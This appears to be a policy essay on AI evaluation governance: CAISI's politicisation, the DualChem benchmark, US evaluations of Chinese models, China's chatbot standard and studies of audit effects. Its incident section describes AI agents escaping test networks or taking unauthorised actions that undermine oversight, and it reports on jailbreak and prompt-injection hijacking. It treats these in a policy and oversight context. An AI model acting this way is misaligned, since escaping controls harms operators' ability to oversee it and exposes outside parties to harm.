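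The White House had already intervened twice that spring. In April it removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Some officials linked his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the White House told CAISI to take down the announcement of its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until the order was complete. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

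The center still publishes some of its research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. On 17 July the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which examines a Chinese model, and it has also published guidance. But the public no longer gets results like those that the American and British institutes published in late 2024 from their pre-release tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models. A government that publishes only the weaknesses of foreign models does little to help its citizens judge the products that most of them use.

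### Closer to the White House

On 12 October 2026 The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to move the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center.

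The Associated Press wrote on 8 November that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Its sources were two former government officials, who remained anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

CAISI's staff work for NIST, which answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president, so they never had a court's independence. But those layers gave the testers some distance from the people who negotiate with AI companies and campaign for the president. Informal reporting removes some of that distance without leaving a clear record of who asked for what. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice added that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows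 risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs both. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration imposed export controls on them, and Transformer reports that the results had little influence. The UK's experience also suggests that an evaluator can be close to the government and still do visible work. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and developers still publish vulnerabilities that her institute found. CAISI is now closer to the president, but as of November its allocation was still only $10 million a year.

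In September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on self-policing, which has made the role of government evaluators less certain. The companies have promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if companies also evaluate themselves and hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can dismiss an auditor it pays but not a government institute, though this matters much less if the institute can't publish its findings.

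### DualChem

The center's focus on weapons also shaped the first benchmark from its partnership with the data company Scale AI. When Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management. Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

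Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, while DualChem uses realistic "dual-use" questions, whose answers could serve a good or bad purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of how to synthesise a protein, since the same process could produce a useful or harmful material. A question therefore counts as dual-use because of what the chemistry makes possible, regardless of the asker's intent.

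Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered around 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models often differed significantly from the experts in judging how serious a question was. They usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dual-use. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

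It is hard to say whether a high accuracy score on DualChem is good or bad. A pharmaceutical chemist would like a model to get everything right, while an official worried about chemical weapons would like it to fail on the most dangerous questions. Accuracy also does not measure *uplift*, the extra help a model gives somebody beyond what they already know. If 20 of 100 novices can complete a procedure with a search engine and 30 of 100 can with a model, the uplift is ten percentage points. A novice who could have found the answer in a textbook gains little from a model that answers correctly, and one who lacks the laboratory skills may gain nothing. On 24 November CAISSI published NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring uplift, and invited comments until 22 February.

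The finding about refusals is more useful, because it suggests that models can identify a risk but still answer. Answering most dual-use questions isn't necessarily a mistake, though, since many of the people who ask them are students or work in industry, and refusing needlessly also has drawbacks. DualChem relies on experts to judge severity, and if those experts often disagreed, some of the models' apparent errors would be matters of opinion.

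Scale withholds the questions from developers and has a commercial interest in the method. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the company could build similar tests for any field the government cared about, and that policy decisions would remain with the government. But choosing the field is itself a policy decision. CAISI's mandate covers chemistry but would not cover a benchmark for discrimination in hiring.

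### What counts as an incident

The center has also defined which failures companies should tell the government about. On 16 October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that misbehave during training or evaluation, in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies recommend steps such as giving agents only the access they need, keeping logs where agents can't tamper with them, and checking that containment works before restarting. They also ask companies to voluntarily share information about incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA, after making any reports that the law requires.

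The agencies call the main type of event an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting the task or ensuring human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The National Law Review explains that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its data is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

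Invented cases show what the definition covers.

| Case | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent told to attack a practice network breaks into a real company | Yes | Nobody told it to leave the practice network |
| An agent finds a way out of the practice network, but a technician happens to disconnect it first | Probably a near miss | The escape was imminent |
| A hidden message on a web page gets an agent to email out customer records | No | An attacker directed the agent |
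| An operator tells an agent to break into a competitor's computers | No | The operator directed the agent |
| A hiring agent follows its instructions and unfairly rejects disabled applicants | No | It stayed within its task and controls |

The stolen customer records would still be a cybersecurity incident, and the rejected applicants could still sue, even though neither event would count as a control incident. A government that counted only control incidents would therefore underestimate the harm that agents cause. The count would also be hard to compare between companies, because each operator sets the rules that its agents can break. If one developer bans its agents from the internet and another allows them to use it, the same visit to a website is a possible incident at the first company and routine at the second, so the stricter developer could look worse.

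In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the guidance is mainly for AI developers. He says four leading developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half of these reached an outside party. None of the victims he names was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also criticises the guidance for excluding attacks that use hidden instructions. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in more guidance for potential victims, but that interest doesn't undermine his point about who was harmed. The agencies did ask developers to notify affected organisations and share evidence with them.

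The narrow definition could be a political choice to ignore other harms, or a way to divide up the work. At a NIST workshop in May, slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, listed discrimination and user error among the ways AI fails unintentionally. Neither fits October's definition. Yet in November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) included harms from misuse and malfunction among the incidents organisations have to manage. NIST is considering a separate part on these harms when it updates its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If NIST publishes that part, dividing up the work will be the better explanation for October's narrow definition.

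The definition may matter outside government before then. The National Law Review's contributors expect it to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits, and expect the ten practices to become a measure of reasonable care. A hospital might sign a contract requiring its supplier to report every "SI control incident" without realizing that the supplier would not have to report an agent that an attacker tricked into leaking patient records.

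### How much of this was political direction?

Political appointees openly rewrote the American center's mandate in 2025, and the White House told NIST which subjects to remove from its risk framework. Journalists' sources, most of them anonymous, say that the White House also removed a director and that administration officials stopped the center from publishing its assessments. This is strong evidence that politicians directed which risks the center should examine, and fairly strong evidence that they controlled what the public could read. None of it shows that anyone altered a test result or ordered the center to abandon a particular test, but the halt in publication makes such interference harder to detect.

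Trump's politics alone do not easily explain the shift, because a Labour government moved its institute away from bias four months before Lutnick did the same in Washington. Both governments may have concluded that weapons and cyberattacks were more urgent dangers and that a small team of specialists should concentrate on them. But the British change came days after a Paris summit where the US vice president attacked excessive AI regulation and both countries declined to sign the joint declaration. The British government may therefore have been adjusting to the US position.

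The motive for the halt is equally uncertain. The GLM-5.2 assessment, published after the halt, described that model's hacking abilities in general terms, so officials evidently did not think every public statement about such abilities was dangerous. They could reply that an unreleased American model is more sensitive than GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and test. The center's test plans from before and after June 2026, and the assessments it finished but did not publish, would help settle whether officials were protecting secrets or avoiding embarrassment. Congress, which began asking in August why the reports had stopped, could request these documents.

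## How do states test one another's models and agree on common tests?

CAISI continued to publish reports on Chinese models after the halt of June 2026. In the AI Action Plan, the White House had told the center to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The models in these reports are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers.

Testing a foreign model takes much less time than deciding what to do with the results. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that the American testers examined DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

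### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI's first published report on Chinese models came out on 30 September 2025. As NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* explains, the center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some private. The main results were:

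- The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.
- Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
- R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models.
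- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party.

For the last result, CAISI put 190 open-ended political questions to the models, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. In a later report, CAISI defined its "CCP alignment score" as the percentage of the Party's talking points that a model's answer agrees with, averaged across answers. An answer that agrees with one of four listed talking points on Taiwan, for example, scores 25%. The "four times" is also a ratio between fairly small numbers. V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to Ticong (2025) in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

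Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk reported that the center, by contrast, acknowledged limits in its methods and did not claim superiority.

### What critics disputed

Hartford called the evaluation a political hit piece in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He makes uncensored models, so he has a stake in how people see open-weight AI, but several of his objections deserve an answer.

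He correctly points out that CAISI found no backdoors or spyware, and CAISI's announcement does not claim otherwise. He also distinguishes between DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' prompts to servers in China, and a downloaded copy, which need not send data anywhere. The distinction matters for privacy but not for hijacking or political slant, because the downloaded copy has those weaknesses too. Tests for the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in them.

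Hartford complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. CAISI did test gpt-oss, which is open-weight, but one model is a weak basis for comparison. Without Meta's Llama or France's Mistral in the test, nobody could tell whether DeepSeek was easy to jailbreak because it was Chinese, because it was open-weight or because the company had spent little on safety training.

I think his strongest objection is that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. The center's instructions are to look for foreign influence in adversaries' systems, which explains the omission. But an official in Brazil who is choosing between GPT-5 and DeepSeek would want to know about both governments' talking points. The finding about DeepSeek does have independent support. Three months before CAISI's report, the China Media Project (2025) cited data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing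 that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled version DeepSeek had released.

Hartford also objects to private benchmarks because outsiders cannot reproduce the results. CAISI's later work on DeepSeek V4 Pro gives the best argument for using private benchmarks.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models that were two months old. CAISI rated it equal to GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek had chosen the benchmarks in its report, while CAISI had fixed its list before seeing any results and had included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

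To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model *i* a capability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*. The probability that the model solves the task is then

*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI reports capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

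The size of the eight-month gap depends on what goes into the average. CAISI weighted five subjects equally. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but on a set of abstract puzzles GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%. A school choosing a model to tutor mathematics could sensibly ignore most of the gap.

Evaluators also disagree about whether the gap between US and Chinese models is growing. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an index by the firm Artificial Analysis shows it staying roughly constant. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the gap narrowing. The institute estimated that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Each evaluator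 used its own tests, so politicians can cite a credible source for whichever trend supports their argument.

| Chinese model | Report | Capability | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks | Repeated about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Similar to GPT-5, eight months older | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
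| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, about six months older | No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32.2% on a hacking benchmark, against 76.2% for leading American models | Completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts |

Several of these results favour the Chinese developer, which counts against the suspicion that CAISI writes its findings to suit its political superiors. The cost result for V4 Pro reversed the one that Lutnick's department had publicised seven months earlier. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking shows that not all Chinese models share the weakness found in DeepSeek's older ones.

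CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two set-ups for comparing GLM-5.2 with American models. To measure maximum capability, the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. To measure safety, they switched those safeguards back on but tested GLM-5.2 without any added filters, because someone who downloads it would get none. Each choice is reasonable for its purpose, but the safety test compares a complete commercial service with a model on its own, and CAISI warns that GLM-5.2 might behave differently on Z.ai's own service.

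The Kimi K3 evaluation was a joint effort with the British institute. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes two tests. In ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The other test simulates a 32-step break-in to a company network that nobody is defending. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5.

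Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the American models were unnamed, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. TechInformed adds that the testers ran only some of their usual tests on K3 because of how they had to host it, and that they based its overall capability estimate on ExploitBench alone. Even so, a gap of 44 percentage points is too large for small differences in set-up to explain.

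In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei equipment, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked, but which was then expensive to remove. The report also warned that Chinese models may differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is possible, since a developer could train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances. But if a good test result cannot clear a Chinese model, its supporters need to explain what evidence could. The same worry applies to an American model whose training nobody outside the company has examined.

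### What China tests for

China tests its own models for political content much more formally than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set out how to do the assessment. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that largely follows it, took effect in November 2025.

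The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of "core socialist values" (8 risks), including calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the country's image, terrorism, pornography and false information
- discrimination (9), for example by ethnicity, religion, sex, age or health
- commercial wrongs (5), such as infringing intellectual property
- violations of individual rights (7), such as privacy and reputation
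- inaccurate or unreliable answers (2), for services such as medical advice that need to be especially dependable

The company must have three banks of questions, and assessors draw samples from them.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
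| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. It also has a political purpose, because the question bank must cover China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. A chatbot therefore can't change the subject every time politics comes up. It has to answer without violating core socialist values, and repeating the official position is presumably the safest way to do that. An answer that helps a model pass the Chinese test would then also raise its alignment score in the American one.

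The pass rates protect some interests better than others. The general bank must have at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the others. A model could get all 20 privacy questions in a bank of 2,000 wrong and still reach 90% overall. The refusal bank has a stricter threshold of 95%, but it covers only the first two groups. A company whose chatbot leaks personal data would still face China's privacy law, but this test might not catch the problem.

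Severe risks from advanced AI got much less attention in 2024. TC260-003 told companies to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons, but it included no test for these dangers. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses loss of control and weapons at greater length. It proposes grading risks by a system's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, but it is guidance and has no question bank or pass rate. A July 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI goes further, proposing "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross. It resembles the safety policies of American developers, but it is also voluntary.

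### Three meanings of "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to pick one. Chinese, American and European texts also apply the idea to different events.

| Is this a security problem? | China's generative AI standard | CAISI's evaluations | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot urges people to overthrow the socialist system | Yes | No | No |
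| A chatbot repeats the Party's account of a massacre | No | Yes, as a possible national security risk | Only if it amounts to manipulation on a large scale |
| A hidden message makes an agent send out passwords | Not among the 31 risks | Yes | Yes, for high-risk systems |
| A thief copies the files of a leading model | Not among the 31 risks | Not tested in these reports | Yes, for models with systemic risk |

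The European entries are the closest to what a computer engineer means by security, which is protecting a system from attackers. The Chinese standard is meant to protect the public and the state from what the system says. CAISI's reports combine the engineer's meaning with a concern about foreign propaganda. The three governments could sign a declaration in favour of "secure AI" without agreeing on which of these events to prevent. They would more easily agree on a test for agent hijacking, since none of them wants an attacker to be able to redirect a bank's software.

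### The international network

Ten governments and institutions have tried to agree on testing methods through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names.

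Members have run several joint tests. In the most informative one, led by Singapore, nine of them tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both the strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the language model that graded the answers varied by language and type of harm. A low failure rate in one language may therefore partly reflect grading errors.

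UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members had agreed on by February 2026. Evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check for errors, state their uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. They should also report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. A few months later, the American and British testers of Kimi K3 did not name their comparison models, which fell short of the agreement on repeatability.

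Members left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the tested ability could lead to harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems rather than models. Some have since offered their own answers. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, except about details such as weapons datasets and working jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French institute advised evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

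In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers. It recommends that evaluators check a sample of the software's marks against human marks, record whether safeguards were on, and look for signs that a model is cheating or has recognised that it is being tested.

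The most detailed advice concerns *elicitation*, or adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do. An evaluator who tunes prompts on the same questions used for the final score will overstate the model's ability. The guidance suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test. For a 200-question benchmark, that is about 50 questions, so a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The network acknowledges that the number of questions reserved matters more than the percentage.

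The guidance excludes red teaming, tests of agents, human uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes the interpretation of results. Members can therefore still disagree about what score is safe enough, which probably made it possible for them to agree on the guidance.

Members don't all describe the network's purpose in the same way. The British institute writes about trust and adoption. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American center's participation is meant to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Advice to report margins of error does not obviously do either, and a Chinese laboratory could follow it just as well.

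### What is ready for an international standard?

China does have a seat on SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies, each participating country has one vote, and the American body runs the secretariat. The network's ten members can write guidance within months and have no formal voting procedure. SC 42 needs broad consensus, which takes years, but governments and trade law recognise its standards. It produced ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that caused the long dispute in Europe's JTC 21.

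Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with international AI standards. They focused on bias in language models and do not claim that their findings apply to every subject. Interviewees respected the traditional standards bodies for their procedures and broad membership, but said that companies rarely adopt international AI standards, partly because industry groups and government institutes publish overlapping documents. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a specification on bias, was not written with language models in mind.

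Roberts and Ziosi recommend that ISO and IEC deal with "trailing-edge" problems, which the field already understands fairly well, while newer and faster organisations write detailed specifications for "leading-edge" ones. ISO and IEC would cover vocabulary and the general steps of risk management, for example. The newer organisations would specify how to test whether an agent can escape its controls, because evaluators could abandon a method after one year and a committee could easily take three to describe it. A clear division would also make it harder for companies and states to go "forum shopping", which means taking a proposal to the body most likely to approve it.

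However, even an old, well-understood problem can be unsuitable for a common standard. Roberts and Ziosi themselves list value-laden questions among the weaknesses of the traditional standards bodies. Engineers can count how often a chatbot criticises a government, and China has required companies to do something similar since 2024. But a vote in SC 42 would not get China and the United States to agree on how often a chatbot should do so. The committee could still standardise how to draw the sample and report the result.

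### Evaluation sovereignty

Countries that build few leading models mostly rely on tests that others wrote. In *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, Deshmukh (2026) argues for "evaluation sovereignty", meaning that a country's own institutions can design, check and audit benchmarks that reflect its languages, laws, risks and priorities. She points to Indian studies that found stereotypes about caste and religion that Western fairness tests capture poorly.

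Other test results support her point about language. Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English but scored much higher for censorship in Chinese, which an English-only test would have missed. The network's joint exercise also found differences between languages in ordinary safeguards. Local tests of legal compliance are equally justified because, as Roberts and Ziosi note, discrimination law varies widely between countries, so an answer that is lawful in one may be unlawful in another.

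The evidence is weaker for Deshmukh's claim that imported benchmarks let American firms keep their influence over what everyone measures. The claim is plausible, but she does not show that a government chose a worse system or neglected a risk because it used an American test. Her article also repeats Baack and colleagues' finding that most advertised benchmarks appear in only one developer's announcements, which does not suggest a single American template.

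Separate tests can be expensive. Suppose 30 countries each require 2,000 answers in their own format, and human marking costs $5 an answer. A developer would pay $300,000 for every new version of its model, which could keep small firms out of most of those markets. Buyers couldn't compare 92% on one country's test with 88% on another's. A government could also design a test that mainly keeps foreign competitors out. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, but, as Roberts and Ziosi explain, the rules allow broad exceptions.

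China already has most of what Deshmukh asks for, including its own institutions, languages, legal norms and security priorities. She worries that China will export its values through benchmarks, yet by her definition China's standard would be a success. A sovereign country's institutions choose its standards, and they may use them to protect minorities from abuse or the government from criticism.

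Countries could avoid much of the cost by sharing the parts of tests that do not depend on local law or culture. Instructions for growing a pathogen are equally dangerous everywhere, so one country could accept another's test for them, provided someone also checks that the safeguards work in its languages. For discrimination or defamation, each country could write its own questions but use the same rules for sampling, marking and reporting. Kenya could then test for insults that only Kenyans would recognise, and a developer could run that test with the software it already uses for Singapore's.

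## How can the political effects of a test or standard be assessed?

Deshmukh's claim that imported benchmarks help American firms influence what other countries measure is hard to check, because nobody can watch the same country choose its AI systems both with and without those benchmarks. The same problem affects every claim about a political effect, since assessing it requires knowing what people would have paid attention to, what rules they would have made, and how they would have behaved and spent their money if the test had not existed. Researchers can only estimate this by comparing with other companies, other countries or earlier years.

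### Use and influence

A government that cites a benchmark in a law has used it, but might have passed the same law anyway. The World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* gives an example from *Doing Business*, an annual report that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a private firm. Rwanda's poverty reduction strategy for 2008 to 2012 cited one of the report's indicators. The citation alone doesn't show whether officials chose a reform because of the indicator or had already planned the reform and cited the indicator to win support for it.

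Promises are also weak evidence. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of audits, reports that Facebook committed to a new advertising system after an audit of the company's effects on civil rights. The reviewers had no information on whether Facebook had made the changes.

Simple comparisons of behaviour can mislead too. Suppose that models from developers who report a safety benchmark give dangerous answers 3% of the time, and models from other developers 9% of the time. The benchmark may have made the first group safer, but companies choose which scores to advertise, so careful developers may also have been more willing to report it. This is called *selection*. Another problem is a *shared cause*. If a scandal over a chatbot's advice to teenagers led researchers to write a benchmark and developers to retrain their models in the same month, the retraining would look like a response to the benchmark.

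A study can underestimate a standard's effect if companies change their behavior in *anticipation* of it. Suppose 40% of companies meet a record-keeping standard when a committee circulates the first draft, 85% meet it on the day of publication and 88% meet it a year later. A study that starts at publication would find an improvement of only 3 percentage points, although many companies may have improved earlier because they knew the standard was coming.

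### Gender Shades

The best-known attempt to measure a benchmark's effect on AI companies concerns software that classifies faces as male or female. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They wanted a balance of men and women and of lighter and darker skin, because about 80% or more of the people in two existing datasets were lighter-skinned. In April and May 2017 they used the photographs to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

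Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
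| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 31.4 |

The benchmark contained about 270 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product got roughly 56 of them wrong in 2017 and 4 in 2018. All three original companies still made more errors on this group than on any other.

Several facts suggest that the audit contributed to the improvement. The companies learned of the 2017 test only after it took place, so anticipation could not have affected the starting figures. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their paper on 19 December 2017. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. The companies did not have the photographs during this period, so they could not simply have trained on a copy of the test, although the paper explained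 how to collect the photographs again.

IBM's improvement had at least one other cause. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, said in February 2018 that the company had been working on the new model for eight or nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the paper, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. That means the work began in about May or June 2017, half a year before IBM received the results. Puri had a reason to say this, since a company looks better if it finds its own faults. But he also said that IBM had used Buolamwini's benchmark to check the new model, and a year later he said their collaboration had informed a new database of a million face images. The audit could therefore have changed or sped up an existing project.

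IBM also reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini reported 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software had at least 99% confidence. Comparing its figure with the 34.7% from 2017 would greatly overstate the improvement, because the two figures come from different scoring rules.

### Measuring both groups twice

Software was improving generally in these years, so some of the reduction in errors would probably have happened without an audit. *Difference-in-differences* is a common method of separating the effect of an event from a general trend. Researchers measure an affected group and a comparison group, both before and after the event. If *A* is the average for the affected group, *B* is the average for the comparison group, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after, then

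estimated effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

Here is an invented example with error rates.

| | Before the audit | After the audit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited companies | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
| Other companies | 28% | 20% | −8 points |
| Estimated effect | | | −12 points |

The other companies improved by 8 points without an audit, so the method attributes only the remaining 12 points to the audit. This assumes that the audited companies would also have improved by 8 points without an audit. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*. They can't check it directly, but they can use several earlier measurements to see whether the two groups' scores were changing by similar amounts before the audit.

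*Actionable Auditing* has no value for *B*₁ because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so it is not a full difference-in-differences study. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they cannot draw conclusions about how fast those two companies' products had improved.

For darker-skinned women, the average error of the three audited companies fell from 30.0% to 7.5%, a drop of 22.5 points. Amazon and Kairos averaged 26.9% in 2018, but their average a year earlier is missing, so the audit's effect can only be estimated roughly. If their earlier average was also 26.9%, the estimated effect is the whole 22.5 points. For the effect to be zero, their earlier average would have to be 49.4%, which is about as bad as guessing. An industry-wide trend is therefore unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Plans at individual companies still could, as IBM's case shows, and comparing three companies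 with two leaves a lot of room for chance.

Amazon and Kairos were also an imperfect comparison group. Raji and Buolamwini picked Amazon after learning that police used its software, and Kairos because it had taken a public interest in Gender Shades. If the first audit had already prompted Kairos to improve, the comparison would understate the audit's effect.

*Saving Face* (2020) later compared different tasks instead. Amazon's and Microsoft's software had the smallest disparities between groups in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly audited the companies, and large disparities on other tasks. A general improvement in the software should have reduced those disparities too. Some tasks may be harder than others, but the pattern fits the paper's suggestion that companies fix only what an audit measures. *Saving Face* also questions whether gender classification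 was worth improving, since even a correct classification can harm people. If it was not, the benchmark may have directed effort towards a task that companies should have dropped.

The audit's wider political influence is harder to estimate. Civil rights groups and politicians cited it when they criticised police use of face recognition. In June 2020 IBM left the market, and Microsoft and Amazon paused sales to police. But these decisions followed nationwide protests over racism and policing, and the companies could have made them without the audit. The protests seem to explain the timing, though the audit probably gave campaigners better arguments.

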